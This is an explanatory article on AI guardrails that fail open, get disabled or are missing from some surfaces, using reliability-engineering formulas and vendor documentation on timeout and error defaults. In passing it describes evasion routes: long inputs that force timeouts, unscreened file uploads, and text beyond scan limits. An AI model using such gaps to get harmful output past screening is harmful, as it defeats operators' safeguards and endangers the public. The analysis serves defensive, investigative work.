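# Fail-open, disabled and undeployed AI guardrails in incident investigation

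## What guardrails and barriers are, and how a guardrail can be absent

An AI guardrail is a check outside the main model, often a learned classifier, that screens inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use guardrails to stop material they consider too dangerous to allow, such as instructions for making weapons. When such material gets through, the guardrail may have misjudged it or may not have been working at the time, and these two problems need different fixes.

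One harmful request, followed through a chatbot service, shows where a guardrail sits. A user asks how to manufacture explosives, an example that *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) also uses. A gateway, the software that carries messages between the user and the model, first sends the text to an input check, which returns a verdict. On "block", the user gets a stock refusal and the question never reaches the main model. On "allow", the main model writes an answer, and the gateway sends that answer to an output check, which again returns "block" or "allow". Only after the second "allow" does the answer appear on the user's screen. (Plenty of guardrail systems have just one of the two checks.)

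The main model may also refuse harmful requests by itself, because developers train it to. This safety training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so it goes wherever the model goes. A guardrail is separate software that somebody has to connect, so an operator can leave it off. *AI Safety Landscape* counts the separation as an advantage, since operators can deploy the checks flexibly and developers can improve the model without working around them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly recommends guardrails as a second layer, because checking outputs before they affect the world is useful when nobody can fully build the right values into the model.

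The same model can be deployed with different guardrails, as Anthropic's products show. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable came with classifiers, which the company describes as "separate AI systems". When they flagged a request, such as one about cyberattacks, an older and less capable model answered instead. Mythos, which was for a small group of approved organisations, had some of those safeguards lifted. The November versions keep this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same request to the same weights can therefore be checked by a classifier in one product and not in the other, and studying the model would not explain the difference.

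### Barriers and the bow tie

Engineers in older industries use a wider term, "barrier", which Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, defined as any physical or non-physical means "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or accidents". A fire wall is a barrier, and so is a second person's check of finished work. Guardrails and safety training are both barriers by this definition, so when a guardrail is missing, the model's safety training may still lead it to refuse to give a harmful answer.

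The bow-tie diagram is the usual way to show barriers. It comes from the management of major accident risks, and *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), a handbook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute, lists users from oil and gas to aviation and healthcare. The "top event", the moment when people lose control of the hazard, is in the middle of the diagram. Lines connect it to its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and the barriers sit on those lines.

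For the explosives request, the top event could be "the model writes usable instructions". The causes on the left include a user who asks outright and a user who presents the question as fiction. On the right, the user reads the instructions and builds a device. The input check and the safety training belong on the left because they can prevent the top event. The output check belongs on the right because it runs after the model has written the text. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) has a similar layout for bioweapons information, with filtered training data on the left and censored outputs on the right. The placement depends on the top event, which a guide from Wolters Kluwer calls "to a large extent a subjective and pragmatic choice". An analyst who chose "the user sees the instructions" would move the output check to the left.

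AI researchers have used the bow-tie diagram for risks of very different sizes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) puts humans losing control of a powerful agent at the center of the diagram. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), interviewers asked developers to draw bow ties for risks in their own agent products.

A guardrail is what engineers call an active barrier, because it has to do something to protect, whereas a fire wall protects just by being in place. CCPS requires every active barrier to have elements that detect, decide and act. In a chatbot service, the check receives the text, the classifier labels it, and the gateway withholds any text labelled "block". If any one of these is missing, the text goes through.

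### Demands

An active barrier only has to work when there is what reliability engineers call a demand. Course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) define a demand as an event or condition that requires the safety function to act, either to prevent an undesired event or to reduce its effects. For a guardrail, a harmful request is a demand, while a harmless one is not, even though the classifier reads both.

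It follows that a guardrail can be off for a whole weekend without anybody noticing, provided that nobody sends anything harmful. It also follows that the quality of a guardrail has no bearing on a demand that arrives while it is off. Take two services, one with a classifier that catches 99 harmful requests in 100 and one with a classifier that catches 80. The better classifier is down between two and three in the afternoon, and a harmful request arrives at twenty past two. For that request, the better classifier gave exactly as much protection as no classifier. NTNU makes the same point about barriers in general: without the barrier, every demand has its negative effect. (Over many demands the catch rate matters again, roughly in proportion to availability, the probability that the guardrail is in place and working when a demand arrives.)

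Sklet uses gas detectors to distinguish effectiveness from reliability. The detectors' effectiveness depends on their type, number and location. Their reliability is the probability that they give a signal once gas reaches them. A sensitive detector with a dead battery scores well on effectiveness but will not warn anyone.

### Three routes to absence

**The guardrail fails open.** A guardrail fails open if the system lets a request continue when the guardrail cannot return a verdict, and fails closed if the system blocks the request instead. For example, suppose a homework-help app allows its input check 800 milliseconds per message. When traffic triples on the first evening of the exam season, the classifier starts to take two seconds, so the gateway stops waiting and forwards each message unchecked, including one that asks how to build a pipe bomb.

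This pattern is well known in software security. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a product designed to fall back, after an error, to a state less secure than other available options. GCVE's copy of the entry, under the same title but with a longer description, traces the weakness to a wish to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs down. It adds that this gives administrators, at the least, a false sense of security.

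Process engineers face the same choice in hardware. NTNU's notes contrast a safety device that needs power to trip with one that needs power *not* to trip. If the power fails, the first kind does nothing, while the second shuts the plant down, perhaps unnecessarily. Many safety devices today are the second kind.

A guardrail can also be built to fail closed, meaning that it blocks when it cannot get a verdict. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks for passwords and confidential data in the prompts programmers send to coding agents. It blocks the prompt if the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, the connection fails, or the reply is unreadable, because a leak is irreversible and a wrongly blocked prompt is merely annoying. In the main test, 93 of 927 replies were not in the required format. The rule as written would have blocked all 93 prompts, but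 the test software extracted the verdicts from the malformed replies instead.

A third option is to fall back to a weaker check, which can be worse than it sounds. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical triage system for Kinyarwanda speakers, which is not strictly a guardrail, but its developers faced the same decision. An early build used a keyword matcher whenever no model was loaded. The matcher caught a small minority of the critical cases and sent most of the rest to the routine queue with a confident message. The developers cannot give exact rates because they did not save the script that produced them. They removed the matcher, arguing that nobody triages a patient whom the system has already triaged. The system now returns an error that tells staff to triage by hand.

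**Somebody disabled the guardrail.** Suppose a garden-supplies retailer runs a support bot whose guardrail keeps blocking customers who ask about fertiliser. An engineer sets it to log verdicts without acting on them, intending to turn blocking back on after adjusting the threshold. Five weeks later, nobody has done so. A customer asks how to turn fertiliser into a bomb. The classifier returns "block" and the log records it, but the gateway still passes the request to the model. In CCPS's terms, the barrier detected and decided but did not act. An investigator who reads only the classifier's log would see the correct verdict and no sign that the request reached the model.

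**Nobody deployed the guardrail on that surface.** A surface is a route by which people use a model, such as an app, an API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model), a region, a file type or an internal test system. Suppose a travel company's guardrail screens every typed message in its app. The company then adds PDF uploads, but no one connects the guardrail to them. If a user puts a harmful request in a PDF, the request bypasses the guardrail, even though the guardrail is working and its settings are correct.

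Developers may publicly disclose that a guardrail is absent. In the June announcement, Anthropic compared several of its models' resistance to misuse in cyberattacks and noted that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, has no blocking safeguards for cybersecurity. Not every absence is a fault, since Mythos users lack some classifiers because Anthropic decided that they should. How to interpret an absence depends on what the operator intended for that surface, so investigation methods tend to separate missing barriers from those that were present but failed.

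The gas detector analogy is awkward here because Sklet counts the number and location of detectors under effectiveness. A room without a detector would therefore be a weakness of the whole detection system, not a case of unavailability. That is a reasonable way to assess a plant, but it seems less helpful for tracing one harmful request, because fixing an uncovered surface requires installing a guardrail there, not improving a classifier elsewhere.

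### Missed detections and deceived guardrails

In a missed detection, the guardrail runs but wrongly judges harmful content acceptable. Missed detections are common. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested OpenAI's moderation service as an input filter for language models and found that it blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries. The service was running throughout, so the other 54% were missed detections. The paper suggests that the service's training data may not have covered well-disguised medical harm.

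Sometimes the wrong answer is an attacker's doing. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed guardrails against jailbreaks, which are inputs that attackers craft to get past a model's safety measures. For a guardrail that inspects the prompt, they write the condition for a successful attack as

Assess(guardrail, P) = allow ∧ JUDGE(R, G) = True

P is the attacker's prompt, R is the model's response and G is the attacker's harmful objective. The first half means the guardrail returned "allow", and the second half means the response met the objective. Both must hold, so the attacker has to deceive the guardrail and get past the model's own safety training.

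The formula assumes a verdict, and none of the invented cases above fits it. In the homework app, the classifier returned nothing in time, so the first term has no value. At the garden retailer, the first term has a value, but it is "block". The travel company's PDF route has no guardrail to put into the formula. Wang and colleagues also define a "pass guardrail rate", the share of jailbreak attempts that the guardrail classifies as safe. This rate is a sensible measure of missed detections, but it cannot show that a guardrail was absent.

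An attacker can also make a guardrail absent, for instance by sending an input so long that the classifier times out on a service that fails open. This is still an absence because the classifier did not misclassify the input.

These cases can look identical in the records. A gateway that fails open treats a missing verdict as an "allow", and if it also logs "allow", a timeout and a misjudgement leave the same trace. PolicyGuard instead blocks on any error. In testing, it let through 13 of the 368 prompts it should have stopped, and those 13 ought to be real misjudgements. Some of its successful blocks, however, could in principle be timeouts that happened to fall on sensitive prompts.

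The right repair depends on whether the guardrail missed something or was absent. Operators fix missed detections by retraining the classifier, changing its threshold or giving it clearer instructions. Park and colleagues improved theirs by editing the plain-text policy that the classifier follows. When it overlooked Korean confidentiality markings, for example, they added two lines about them, and the whole revision took about 15 minutes. If the classifier had been off, neither those lines nor perfect accuracy would have helped. To fix an absence, operators have to change the time limit or the error handling, switch the guardrail back on, or install one on the surface that lacked it. Turning a guardrail back on, however, does not help with the requests it would have misjudged anyway.

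A correct verdict that arrives too late is a borderline case of an absent guardrail. Many chatbots show an answer word by word while the model is still writing it, so an output check may return "block" after the user has read the dangerous part. This is not a missed detection, because the guardrail ran and its verdict was correct. Sklet measures a barrier's response time from the deviation that should have activated it until the barrier has *fulfilled* its function, and he treats response time as part of a barrier's availability. If the function is to keep the text from the user, a late "block" has not fulfilled it. His definitions therefore suggest that this case is closest to a guardrail that fails open, since the service released the text before it had a verdict. Even a short delay can be enough. PolicyGuard screens prompts and holds them until it has an answer, but its timings give a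 sense of scale: half of its verdicts took more than about 0.7 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 2.4. A late verdict can still help on the right-hand side of the bow tie, where the service might delete the message or suspend the account, but by then the user may have copied the text.

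## How much protection an absent guardrail costs

The protection an operator loses while a guardrail is off depends on how many harmful requests arrive during that time. Engineers who maintain shutdown valves and gas detectors have calculated this kind of loss for decades. Most of their method applies to guardrails, but guardrails do not meet one of its conditions.

### Probability of failure on demand

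Sklet's distinction between effectiveness and reliability applies to shutdown valves as well as gas detectors. An internal leak makes a valve less effective but does not lower the probability that it closes when needed. BowTieXP, Wolters Kluwer's bow-tie software, instead combines reliability and adequacy into one effectiveness rating, so a classifier that misses some harmful messages could get the same middling score as one that is off on Sundays.

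The usual measure of whether a barrier works when needed is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), used in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its process-industry version. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on software reliability, quotes the definition of PFD as a system's "safety unavailability" to perform its safety function when a demand occurs. Engineers mostly use the average over time, which Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* interprets as both the average probability that the system cannot respond to a demand and the average fraction of time it is down. A PFD of 0.01 means one unanswered demand in a hundred, or about 88 hours of downtime a year.

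The software chapter argues that a function is available if the system performs it at all, successfully or not. By that argument, software that never goes down but sometimes gives a wrong result has an average PFD of zero, and its error rate is a separate quantity. The standard is less clear-cut, because one of its notes also counts failures that the demand itself causes. For guardrails, it seems most practical to let PFD cover all failures, including missed detections, and to use "unavailability" for the part due to absence.

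### Silent failures

Suppose a change to a configuration file switches a guardrail off and no alarm sounds. Nobody notices until somebody tests it, for example by sending a harmful prompt and seeing whether the gateway blocks it. Let λ be the number of silent switch-offs per year and τ the time between tests, in years. If every test finds the fault and the operator fixes it at once, the probability that the guardrail is off at time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The average over the whole interval is

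(1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

The formula also makes sense without calculus. A guardrail is about equally likely to be switched off at any point between two tests, so on average this goes undetected for half the interval.

If a guardrail is silently switched off once a year and tested every 30 days, it is off for (30/365)/2, or about 4.1%, of the time. Daily tests reduce this to 0.14% because the switch-offs end sooner, although they are just as frequent. The 4.1% is an average, as the probability that the guardrail is off climbs from zero just after a test to about 8% just before the next one.

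Engineers disagree about whether to include human mistakes in such a formula. IEC 61508 requires numbers only for random hardware failures. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook used in the Norwegian oil industry, argue for including human and design errors too, because these can be the main reason a safety system fails. One of their examples is a safety loop that workers leave in override after maintenance, which is essentially what the garden-supplies retailer did with its log-only setting. Their argument is convincing for guardrails, which have no physical parts to wear out. But the assumption of a constant λ is weak here, because an engineer is more likely to switch a guardrail off during a product launch than at quieter times, so the 4.1% is best read as a rough indication of scale.

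The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. Hauge and colleagues describe a gas detector that workers test by feeding gas through a special port, which cannot reveal that the main ports are blocked. A guardrail's health check can have the same flaw if it calls the classifier directly and gets the right verdict while the gateway ignores verdicts altogether. The instrument maker Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* has a formula for this. If the test can find a share C of the faults, and the system runs for L years, then

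unavailability ≈ Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

If a service runs for two years and a daily test finds 90% of switch-offs, the first term (detection delay) is about 0.1%, but the second (missed switch-offs) is 10%. This operator is worse off than one who tests monthly and finds every switch-off.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, limits the λτ/2 approximation to systems that face at most one demand a year and at most two per test. Guardrails break this condition, since a popular chatbot might get twenty harmful requests in a day. The formula still gives the fraction of time the guardrail is off, but the consequences are different. In a chemical plant, a test usually finds the hidden fault before any demand arrives, so nobody gets hurt. On the chatbot, practically every switch-off that lasts a day coincides with at least one harmful request. An average switch-off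 lets about 300 of them through unscreened with monthly tests, and about 10 with daily ones. The operator can't count on these requests to reveal the fault, because a harmful answer on a user's screen sets off no alarm at the company.

### Time spent bypassed

Sometimes everybody knows that the barrier is off. Process engineers call this a bypass, and Bridges and Massello (2025), in *Using IE and IPL Failure Rates to Establish Maximum Out of Service*, give a simple way to count it. During a bypass the PFD is 1. If B is the fraction of time in bypass and PFD₀ is the barrier's ordinary PFD, then

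average PFD = B + PFD₀ × (1 − B)

The garden retailer's guardrail spent five weeks in log-only mode, which is 9.6% of a year. If it misses 5% of harmful requests when working, its average PFD for the year is 14.1%, nearly three times what the operator would expect from the classifier's test results.

Bridges and Massello use the formula to set time limits on bypasses. They let a bypass raise the average PFD to at most about 3.2 times its normal value, an increase of half an order of magnitude. A barrier that normally fails one time in 10 can then be off for 80 days a year, one that fails one time in 100 for 8 days, and one that fails one time in 1,000 for 19 hours. So the more reliable a classifier is, the less time an operator can leave it off. The paper also advises never bypassing two protections against the same accident at once.

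IEC 61511 also requires a plant to define a maximum bypass time and to provide compensating measures, the temporary protections that stand in for the barrier, according to clauses quoted in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016). Derbyshire warns that plants often claim an overly optimistic eight-hour repair time, so bypasses last much longer than planned. The trade site Instrumentation Tools says the standard also requires alarms to keep working during a bypass. The retailer's log-only mode arguably met the alarm requirement, but nobody had set an end date or put anything in the guardrail's place.

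Redundant equipment can make some bypasses unnecessary if staff repair one piece at a time. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example of two devices, either of which can provide the protection alone. If workers disconnect both for a month whenever one needs repair, the known downtime contributes about 57 times as much to the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as hidden failures do. An operator who updates two copies of a classifier at once makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

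### A formula for guardrails

A shutdown valve protects one pipe, and everybody knows which. With a guardrail, one also has to ask whether it was on the route that the request took. Four things have to go right for a harmful request to meet an effective check:

P(effective check) = c × e × u × d

- c is the probability that the demand arrives on a surface that has a guardrail.
- e is the probability that the guardrail is on and set to act, given that the surface has one.
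- u is the probability that it returns a verdict in time, given that it is on.
- d is the probability that it detects the harm, given that it returns a verdict in time.

Each probability is conditional on the ones before it, so the formula is correct even when the four are related. But each has to be measured on the right population. For instance, a detection rate from a quiet test bench may differ from the d for real harmful requests at nine in the evening.

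For an example with invented numbers, let c = 0.90, e = 0.99, u = 0.995 and d = 0.95. The product is 0.842, so 15.8% of harmful requests meet no effective check. Out of 1,000 harmful requests:

| What happens | Requests |
|---|---|
| They arrive on a surface without a guardrail | 100 |
| The guardrail is off | 9 |
| The guardrail returns no verdict in time | 4.5 |
| The guardrail misses the harm | 44 |
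| Total without an effective check | 158 |

Suppose the operator can make only one improvement. Improving the classifier to d = 0.99 reduces the unprotected share from 15.8% to 12.2%, while covering the remaining surfaces, so that c = 1, reduces it to 6.4%. Even a perfect classifier would leave 11.3% unprotected, because those requests never reach it. If c were already 0.99, improving the classifier would help more. Raising a factor from x to y multiplies the protected share by y/x, so the lowest factor has the most room for improvement.

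The main model may still refuse many of the 158 people whose requests meet "no effective check". The formula also counts every demand equally, although fulfilling a request for a nerve agent would do far more harm than fulfilling one for a rude limerick.

### Why uptime misleads

Operators often measure availability as uptime, the percentage of minutes for which a service is running, but uptime can understate how often a guardrail is absent when it is needed. A guardrail with 99.5% uptime is down for about 50 minutes a week. If those minutes all fall at peak load, the guardrail might be absent for 5% of the week's harmful requests, ten times the share of minutes it is down.

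Textbooks equate PFD with downtime, which holds when demands arrive at random times. This is a poor assumption for guardrails, because heavy traffic causes timeouts and also brings more requests of every kind, including harmful ones. Sklet reprints a list of requirements for barriers, one of which is that changes to the main system must not exceed the barrier's capacity. A company that doubles its number of users without enlarging its guardrail service breaks that requirement. Timing can also reduce the number of missed demands, since a guardrail that is down for maintenance every night at four may miss hardly any.

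A better measure is demand-weighted availability, the share of harmful requests that arrive while the guardrail is working. Nobody knows exactly which requests are harmful, so in practice an operator would have to measure the share of *all* requests that got a verdict in time. That is much better than counting minutes, but it can overstate the protection if harmful requests time out more often than ordinary ones, which is plausible because some jailbreaks are very long.

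### One service behind several checks

A company may screen both inputs and outputs and count the two checks as separate layers. If each check fails on 5% of harmful requests, and the failures are independent, both fail on only 0.25%. But if both checks call the same classifier service, and that service is down for an additional 1% of harmful requests, the share that passes both checks rises to about 1.25%. The outage accounts for four-fifths of that share. A bow-tie diagram would still show the two checks as separate barriers, one on each side of the top event.

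Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it tends to dominate wherever there is redundancy. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with three identical components, two of which must work. If 10% of failures hit all three at once, those shared failures contribute 87% of the probability of failure on demand (PFD). This is because the IEC 61508 formulas, as given in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), square the rate of independent failures, which makes a small number tiny. The rate of shared failures is not squared, only multiplied by half the test interval plus the repair time. Adding a third or fourth check on the same service would not reduce the contribution from shared failures.

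The shared part need not be the classifier. It could be a login credential that expires, a network connection, or one configuration switch that governs the app, the API and an internal tool. Lundteigen and Rausand handle such things, a power supply for example, as a separate component that must work for anything else to work. The main model's safety training is the one protection in this example that an outage of the guardrail service leaves alone. (Even without any outage, 0.25% is probably too low if the same classifier does both checks, since a disguise that fools it on the way in may fool it on the way out.)

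### Failing open or failing closed

An operator could eliminate the harm from missing verdicts by failing closed. Lundteigen and Rausand make the equivalent point about plants: if operators stop the process during repairs, the downtime adds nothing to the PFD. The plant still loses production. Hauge and colleagues insist that "safe" failures also do harm, through lost output, pollution from burning off gas, and the hazards of restarting the plant. They recommend weighing the loss of safety against the rate of unnecessary shutdowns. For a chatbot, the equivalent is lost service for people who asked something harmless.

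The two can be compared for a single request that has no verdict. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, m the probability that the main model gives a harmful answer if nothing stops it, H the average harm from such an answer, and L the loss from refusing a harmless request. Failing open has an expected loss of p × m × H. Failing closed has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. Failing closed is better when

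p × m × H > (1 − p) × L

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, the model answers a fifth of those, and each wrongly refused customer costs five cents. Failing closed is then better if the average harmful answer does more than about $2,500 of damage. For a homework app where "harmful" mostly means crude jokes, failing open looks right. A service that could help somebody make a pathogen should fail closed, because the damage could be far more than $2,500. The damage from a wrongful refusal, L, can also be large. If a health chatbot refuses a message from somebody describing a heart attack, the refusal may do more damage than most of the answers the guardrail is meant to stop.

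Two of these quantities are easy to get wrong. One is p, the probability of harm *given that there is no verdict*, which attackers can raise by causing timeouts on purpose. If one in 100 of the requests without a verdict is harmful, instead of one in 10,000, the threshold drops from $2,500 to about $25. The other is L, the cost per refusal, which grows with the length of the outage. A customer who gets errors for a minute tries again, but after an afternoon of errors the customer may leave. Somebody at the company may also switch the guardrail off to restore service, which removes the protection from every later request too. An operator who wants to fail closed therefore needs a guardrail that seldom goes down, and it may make sense to choose between failing open and failing closed separately for each surface.

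### People who look for the gap

The calculation with c, e, u and d assumes that people making harmful requests don't seek out unscreened routes. The value c = 0.90 might be accurate on the day the operator measures it, when most of these people type their requests into the app. But if they learn that PDF uploads aren't screened, and half of those who type switch to PDFs, c falls to 0.45. The share of harmful requests without an effective check then rises from 15.8% to about 58%, even though the operator has changed nothing.

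This movement also means that a better classifier helps less than the formula suggests, because raising d blocks more people in the app and some of them will try another route. The original figure may be about right for a casual user who gives up after one refusal, but it is close to meaningless for a determined one, since c is effectively zero as soon as that person finds an uncovered surface. Covering the last 10% of surfaces therefore helps more than the drop from 15.8% to 6.4% indicates.

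Repeated attempts on the *same* surface are harder to assess because they are not independent. If they were, someone with a 15.8% chance of getting past on each attempt would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in five. According to the software chapter, a program that fails on a given input will always fail on it, and a classifier that behaves this way will keep blocking a prompt it has blocked once. Sending the same text five times to a working guardrail therefore gains little, unless the service fails open, in which case each attempt is another chance of a timeout. Rewording the request gives the classifier a new input, but how much that helps depends on the classifier and cannot be inferred from the average d.

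## What product documentation says happens when a guardrail times out or errs

When a guardrail returns nothing, the software's behavior determines whether resending a prompt gives an attacker another chance. Vendors usually set a default behavior, which operators can often change, but only if they know it exists. Defaults differ between products and sometimes between two faults in the same product.

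### Where one request can go wrong

Suppose a bank runs a support chatbot whose gateway and guardrail are separate programs, perhaps from separate companies. A customer pastes in a long message, attaches a scanned letter and presses Enter. To get a verdict it can rely on, the gateway needs all of the following to go well:

1. **The content is of a type the guardrail can read.** If the guardrail reads only text, the scanned letter goes unchecked.
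2. **The gateway can connect.** The network may be down, or the vendor may not run the guardrail in that region.
3. **The guardrail answers in time.** A busy classifier may still be working when the time limit expires.
4. **The reply is not a server error.** Web services report the outcome as a number: 200 means success, 400 means the service rejected the request, and numbers from 500 up mean the server itself had a problem.
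5. **The gateway can read the verdict.** If the classifier is a language model, it may write a chatty paragraph where the gateway expects "allow" or "block".
6. **The verdict covers the whole message.** The guardrail may have stopped reading partway, or the detector behind it may have crashed.

When any of these fails, the software can pass the message on, block it, or send it to a weaker check. If the connection drops or the reply is unreadable, the gateway can detect that it has no verdict. But if the guardrail checks only half the message and finds nothing wrong, it returns an ordinary "allow", so a rule for missing verdicts doesn't apply.

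### Google and Microsoft

Google's guardrail service, Model Armor, can screen traffic to the Gemini models on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening and continues with the request if Model Armor is unavailable in a region where the platform runs, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google Cloud warns that this can "occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses".

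Some setup mistakes block requests instead of letting them through. Operators save their filter settings in a "template", and a request fails with an error if the platform routes it to a region that has Model Armor but lacks that template. If the region has no Model Armor at all, the request goes through. In blocking mode the platform also reports permission and quota problems. The documentation doesn't spell out whether "reports" means that the request fails, but that seems likely. If so, a traffic surge could stop messages by using up the quota, or let them through by overwhelming Model Armor itself.

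What remains when Model Armor drops out depends on the configuration. The platform has safety filters of its own, but it ignores them for any request that names a Model Armor template. Google Cloud does not say whether they come back if Model Armor is then unreachable. If they don't, the model's safety training is the only barrier left. An operator who uses project-wide "floor settings" instead can run both sets of filters on the same request, and the platform's own filters should then survive a Model Armor outage. (The command that adds the platform to those floor settings starts in inspect-only mode, so it blocks nothing until somebody changes the mode. The garden-supplies retailer would recognise the problem.)

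Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud also fails open. An April 2026 version of *Content filtering overview* says that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The application receives status 200 and a normal answer, except that the `content_filter_results` field contains an error object with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered".

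Microsoft advises developers to check for that object, which in effect leaves them to decide whether the application fails open or closed. It fails closed for its users if it discards any answer carrying the error, and fails open if it doesn't check. The check is also easy to get wrong. An October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes the same behaviour but calls the field `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". Either the name changed or one of the pages had a typo, and code that looks for the wrong spelling will never find an error.

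Like Google's platform, Microsoft's newer Foundry platform stops a request when there is a setup mistake. It returns an error if an application asks for a guardrail by a name that does not exist. Setup mistakes may plausibly be treated differently from outages because a wrong name shows up the first time a developer tests the application, when stopping does little harm, whereas an outage affects live customers. But an operator who has only seen setup errors might reasonably believe that the system fails closed.

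### Gateways with more than one setting

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to models from many companies and can call outside guardrails on the way. Its `unreachable_fallback` setting controls what happens when it cannot reach a guardrail. In LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, which covers one such guardrail, the default is `fail_closed`, which means LiteLLM returns an error and sends nothing to the model. An operator can instead choose `fail_open`, which lets requests continue and logs the failure when the guardrail is unreachable or returns an invalid reply. If the guardrail does return a "block" decision, LiteLLM blocks the request under either setting.

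A second setting, `default_on`, is false by default, so the guardrail runs only on requests that name it. If a programmer forgets to include the name, the message goes to the model unscreened. `unreachable_fallback` doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the guardrail can't be reached.

Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* describes a guardrail that connects to the same gateway and looks for passwords and personal data. LiteLLM calls Fiddler's server, which calls the detection models, and each call has its own failure setting. If LiteLLM cannot reach the server, `unreachable_fallback` applies, and its default is to block the request. If LiteLLM reaches the server but a detection model times out or crashes, `failure_mode` applies, and its default is to let the request through.

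LiteLLM cannot detect the second kind of failure, because Fiddler's server replies with status 200 and the action `NONE`, just as it does for a clean message. Only Fiddler's own log records that the check failed. An operator who only sets `unreachable_fallback` to `fail_closed` is therefore protected when the network fails, but not when the detector does. An overloaded detector, which caused the trouble in the homework app, falls under the setting that is open by default.

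Fiddler gives backward compatibility as the reason for the open default and recommends `closed` where security matters. Its sample configuration sets both options to `closed`, so operators who copy it get more protection than those who leave the options out. The documentation is unclear on whether `unreachable_fallback` covers a plain 500, perhaps the most ordinary server error. According to a comment in the sample, it covers every error in the 500s, but the fuller description lists only 502, 503 and 504, so an operator would have to test what happens.

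TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* describes three strategies an operator can choose. "Enforce" blocks requests on a violation or a guardrail error. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets requests through when the guardrail errs. "Audit" lets everything through and logs it. TrueFoundry suggests starting with Audit, moving to the error-ignoring strategy "once things look right", and using full enforcement when strict compliance requires it. This is sensible advice for avoiding outages, but an operator who stays on the error-ignoring strategy has a guardrail that fails open. TrueFoundry's built-in content moderation calls OpenAI's moderation service, and its detectors for personal data and prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions in the input) call Microsoft's. A fault at either company can therefore disable a check that the operator thinks of as TrueFoundry's.

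### Libraries that treat an error as no violation

Some developers call guardrails from a code library inside the application instead of using a separate gateway. OpenAI publishes one such library, Guardrails. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a check that finds a violation triggers a "tripwire", which stops execution by default. If the check itself hits an error, OpenAI's *Quickstart* says that by default the library returns `tripwire_triggered=False` and the application continues. The library returns the same value when a message passes the check.

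OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe", meaning that the service continues uninterrupted, and calls the strict alternative, which raises an error, "fail-secure". The term "fail-safe" could mislead readers who work in process plants, where a fail-safe valve moves to its safe position when it loses power.

OpenAI's example of a broken check is an invalid model name, which is worse than a timeout because it persists until someone fixes it. If a developer mistypes the name of the model that runs the check, the check fails on every message from the first day. The failure is silent, so the guardrail stays off unnoticed until someone sends a prompt it should have blocked. A strict default would expose the typo within minutes.

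The security company Mend has a similar library, with the same name for the strict setting. By default, according to Mend's *Error handling*, a broken check does not count as a violation and the request can continue. Mend's library leaves a clearer record of the failure, because the result contains `execution_failed=True` and the original error. Mend's *Enforcement* adds that the library does not block detected violations by default either. It reports them and leaves the application to act. A developer who switched from OpenAI's library to Mend's and kept the defaults would therefore lose automatic blocking of detected violations, and requests could still continue after a check failed to run.

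The table sets out what each product does if nobody changes the settings.

| Product | Trigger | Default | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Missing in the region, unreachable, or internal error | Request continues | No marker described; screening results are visible only with Cloud Logging on |
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Template missing in the region | Request fails | "Template not found" error |
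| Azure filter (Microsoft) | Filter down or too slow | Request continues | Status 200 with `content_filter_error` |
| Vigil Guard on LiteLLM | Guardrail unreachable or reply invalid | Request fails | Error to the application |
| Fiddler on LiteLLM | Fiddler's server unreachable | Request fails | Status 400 |
| Fiddler on LiteLLM | Detector timeout or crash | Request continues | Status 200 with `NONE`; entry in Fiddler's log |
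| OpenAI Guardrails (OpenAI) | Check fails to run | Request continues | `tripwire_triggered=False` |
| Mend's library (Mend) | Check fails to run | Request continues | `execution_failed=True` and the original error |
| PolicyGuard (Park and colleagues) | Timeout, connection or login failure, unreadable verdict | Prompt blocked | No separate marker described |

TrueFoundry is not in the table because its behaviour depends on the strategy. The table shows a rough pattern in which the two gateway integrations block when they cannot reach the guardrail, while the cloud platforms and the libraries continue. The sample is small, and I would not expect the pattern to hold everywhere. But because the defaults differ, an investigator learns very little from being told "we use a guardrail with the default settings".

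### Content that is too long or of the wrong type

Fiddler scans up to 50,000 characters per request by default. If a programmer pastes in a 60,000-character error log with a database password on the last line, the detector scans the first 50,000 characters, finds nothing and returns a verdict, and the whole log goes to the model. If the operator has set `failure_mode` to `closed`, Fiddler blocks the message instead. Whatever the setting, it blocks text over the limit in tool-call arguments, the instructions an AI agent sends to other software.

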